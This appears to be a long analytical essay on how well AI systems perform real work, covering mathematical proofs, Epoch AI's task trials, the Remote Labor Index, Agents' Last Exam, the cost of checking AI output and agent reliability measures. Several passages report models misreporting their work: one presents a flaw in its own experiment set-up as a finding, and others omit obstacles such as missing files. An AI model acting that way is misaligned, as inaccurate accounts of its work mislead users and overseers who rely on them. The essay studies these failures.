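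M is the weak point because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure that Kwa takes from METR's first trial, M falls to 4.4 and U to about 2. Researchers may also write code they would otherwise never have bothered with. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

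### Open problems in mathematics

The organisers of the Mathematical Olympiad already had solutions to the problems that AI solved there in 2025. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

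The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is one of many recent results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

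Two of the main complaints about SWE-bench Verified don't apply to new proofs verified by a proof checker. No model could have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and the checker enforces the standard of correctness that mathematicians want. The results therefore show that models' mathematical ability extends well beyond tests.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of how often an attempt succeeds. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, and the share it solved completely is lower.

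OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, 0.4% of the total, the next day because of a sign error, though one day is a short time to find mistakes. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proof code, which leaves nearly 400 that people have to check by reading.

Sceptics can object that such successes are a selected sample. The public hears far more about the 372 problems than about the other 3,600 or so, and a user with a new problem should expect the model to fail. Mathematics also suits the training of reasoning models unusually well, because a program can check a proof. The same pattern appears in AI research, where METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

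Optimists reply that a proof of an open problem is valuable in itself, whereas a benchmark answer matters only for what it indicates about other tasks. The proof stays correct however many other attempts failed. Failures do add work, so whether a system that fails nine times in ten is worth using depends on how easily people can pick out its successes. The objection about selection is also weaker for OpenAI's release than for a single famous proof, because the number of problems attempted is known.

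The reply holds for mathematics, but it gives little reason to expect equal progress on work that no program can check. Whether work can be checked also doesn't fully explain where AI does well. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs without help, though these require noticing that something looks wrong. They completed only 25% of the tasks involving the code that runs models for users, which engineers can test.

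## Where the two cases part on finished work and the cost of checking it

Sceptics and optimists can accept nearly all of this evidence and still disagree about partly correct work and about mistakes. Optimists see partly correct work as a stage on the way to doing the whole job, while sceptics point out that no client will pay for two-thirds of a floor plan. As for mistakes, an AI that often fails can still save time if someone can spot the failures quickly, but it may waste more time than it saves if they are hard to find.

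### Partial success on Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch marked the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

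In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Such a study can earn rubric credit for its plan and code, but its finding would mislead anyone who relied on it.

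Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the required quality. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, and the main result won't show how many tasks AI has learned to do.

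*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a new round of testing on those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results.

Real progress could stay hidden in results like these. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an AI meets each one independently. If it meets each requirement 65% of the time, it meets all ten, and so finishes the job, in about 1% of attempts. At 90% it finishes the job in 35% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. Under these assumptions, finished work stays rare for a long time as the AI improves and then becomes common quite quickly.

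The picture is wrong if some requirements are much harder than the rest. An AI that always meets the same nine of ten requirements but never the tenth averages 90% and never finishes a task. Hong and colleagues suspect something like this, since the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Evidence from a much larger set of tasks supports the optimists more. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks. It found that AI was improving continuously across a broad range of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But it included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it left out much of the design work that Epoch's models did badly.

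### Tests of complete jobs

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and give no credit for partial success. They count a project as automated only if the AI's result is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 led the July 2026 update at 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5 is older than the models in Epoch's tests, so the best rate today may well be higher.

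Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July update, the Center also gave the agents better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Users can set up a critic too, so the gain still matters in practice. But the Center doubted that a client would accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed. One was a 3D model of an engagement ring that looked good at first, but closer inspection showed problems with the prongs.

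The index's results are also a reason not to extend METR's time horizon beyond the fields it comes from, because success did not fall as projects got longer. Current models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Agents' Last Exam, a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much a score depends on whether partial work counts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026) introduced the test in June. Its long professional tasks come from 55 sub-industries and have checkable outcomes. In July, *‘Far from human level’* (The College Fix, 2026) reported that popular models had scored below 25%. Much higher figures followed in the autumn.

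The early figures were pass rates, the share of tasks completed in full. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Fable 5. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* includes newer models and lists both a pass rate and a score that gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the tasks and scored 63.2%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% and scored 59.3%. The best pass rate has therefore risen by about 14 points since June, and partial credit adds about 25 points to each model's result for the same work.

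The set of tasks also changed. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the exam, lists 147 public tasks, while the highest result in LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, 75.8, is an average rubric score on a version with 122. The summer and autumn figures differ in models, tasks and scoring, and scoring makes the largest difference measurable from the published results.

If a passed task earns full marks, Opus 5.5 must have earned about 40% of the available credit on the tasks it did not pass. Its average is close to the 65% that the leaders reached at Epoch, where they finished no tasks to the required standard. A model can therefore average around 65% whether it finishes more than a third of the tasks or none. Averages also hide the difference between easy and hard tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a summary of a talk by two of the exam's developers, reports that in June agents passed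 fewer than 1% of the tasks in the exam's hardest tier.

Even a high pass rate would not mean AI could take over an occupation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expected progress on these tests to come with real usefulness, but considered the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. In the same month, Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, the test of knowledge work from 44 occupations, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

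### When it pays to try the AI first

An employer can leave aside the question of what counts as progress and ask whether it is cheaper, on average, to let the AI try a task before a person does it. Let H be the cost of a person doing the task, A the cost of the AI's attempt, V the cost of checking it and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch, the average cost of trying the AI first is

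A + V + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when

p > (A + V) / H

Suppose that a person needs four hours to do a task, and that the AI's attempt and the check together cost the equivalent of one hour. The AI is then worth trying if it succeeds more than 25% of the time, even if it fails on most tasks. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves.

The result changes a great deal if some failures get past the check. Let m be the share of failures that the check misses, and L the cost of each missed failure. The condition becomes

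p > 1 − (H − A − V) / ((1 − m)H + mL)

If the check misses a tenth of failures and each missed failure wastes 100 hours, the required success rate rises from 25% to about 78%. If it misses only one failure in a hundred, the required rate is about 40%. A better check can therefore make the same model worth using.

The same calculation covers partial success, where a person can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If repairs take 1.4 hours and the check catches every failure, each task takes at most 2.4 hours instead of four, even if the AI never finishes one on its own. If repairing the work takes as long as redoing it, partial success saves no time. A score of 65% is compatible with either, because the missing 35% may take minutes to fix or may be most of the work. Quick repairs also don't help with failures that nobody notices. If every attempt needed the 1.4-hour repair, but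 the check missed a tenth of them and each miss added 100 hours, the average would be about 12 hours a task.

The formula treats the person's own work as free of mistakes. Since people make mistakes too, the real comparison is somewhat kinder to AI.

The cost of the attempt can matter as well. Opus 5.5's run on Agents' Last Exam cost an estimated $1,340, or about $9 a task if it covered the 147 public ones, which is small beside a professional's fee. But projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth about $580 each on average, so with a success rate of 15.8%, the attempt and the check must together cost less than about $92 per project to save money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Spending all of that would lose money on average even if checking were free, unless the client could repair the failures cheaply or knew in advance which projects suited the AI. Kan,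 Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a floor plan

The effort needed to check AI's work helps explain why AI has been so much more useful in mathematics than in open-ended office work. When a computer can check a proof, checking takes little effort and almost no errors get through, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. People might otherwise spend years on the same problem, so it makes sense to use a model even if it makes progress on only 9% of the problems it receives, as OpenAI's did in October.

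Office work has no such checker. The Center for AI Safety tried to build one, but it was too lenient. The checker was an AI agent that opened the AI's files and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted it to agree with human evaluators about earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the human evaluators' 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with their 8.33%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order.

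Even if the judge accepted every project that people had accepted, it must also have passed about 12% of GPT-5.5's failures and 11% of Opus 4.8's. These rates are close to the one in ten assumed above, at which the AI had to succeed 78% of the time. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a checker has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. A human professional would do that, but their time makes the check expensive.

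Work is easier to check when the model reports the difficulties it had. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so users may be able to prevent many of them.

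Omissions like these do more damage than an ordinary failure. If the output notes that a file was missing, the user can supply it and rerun the task. If it doesn't, the user has to discover that part of the work has no basis, and the finished document may give no hint of it. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch had the same defect, because the write-up presented a fault in the set-up as a result. Epoch saw a wider pattern in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, and Epoch AI subtitled the newsletter version "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

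Simple errors may be a shrinking part of the problem. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Fable 5.2, thinks the model is close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the remaining jaggedness is hard to pin down because it "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Neither he nor the other AI systems he used as checkers found any major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the second was a childish game about ringing bells, and the model explained the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them.

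Both sides can use this example, because the AI made each fix in minutes but found none of the problems itself. Someone with a sense of what the course should be like had to point them out. A program can detect a broken link, but it takes a knowledgeable reader to find faults of taste and judgement. Mollick chose the projects himself and was generally impressed, so his account illustrates the kind of fault that remains but doesn't show how common it is.

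### Reliability over repeated runs

A more reliable system also needs less checking, because a user can stop checking the kinds of task on which it never fails.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton team, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defined twelve measures in four groups:

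- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways and, in separate runs, gave tools a 20% chance of failing. The 165 tasks from GAIA required agents to browse the web and work with files, while those from τ-bench simulated customer service at an airline. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

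For each task, the main measure of consistency is

(2q − 1)²

where q is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Many models coped well with faulty tools but did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Safety results were better, with recent models breaking far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

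Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did. On GAIA, however, models had not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer, and is right 80% of the time, doesn't help its user decide which answers to check.

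Agents may still finish more work than they did two years ago, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from success rate. By their measure, a model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in half its attempts has become less consistent, even though it is more useful. Their evidence is also limited, since they tested each benchmark with only one set of agent software and used only 26 customer-service tasks. The narrower conclusion, that higher accuracy has not made it much easier to tell when an agent will fail, still matters to anyone who wants to leave one unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

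Some later work turns these measures into conditions for use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs, with more runs where mistakes are more serious, and for minimum results that testers set before they begin. It keeps the measures separate, so a high success rate cannot make up for breaking rules or failing to recover from errors.
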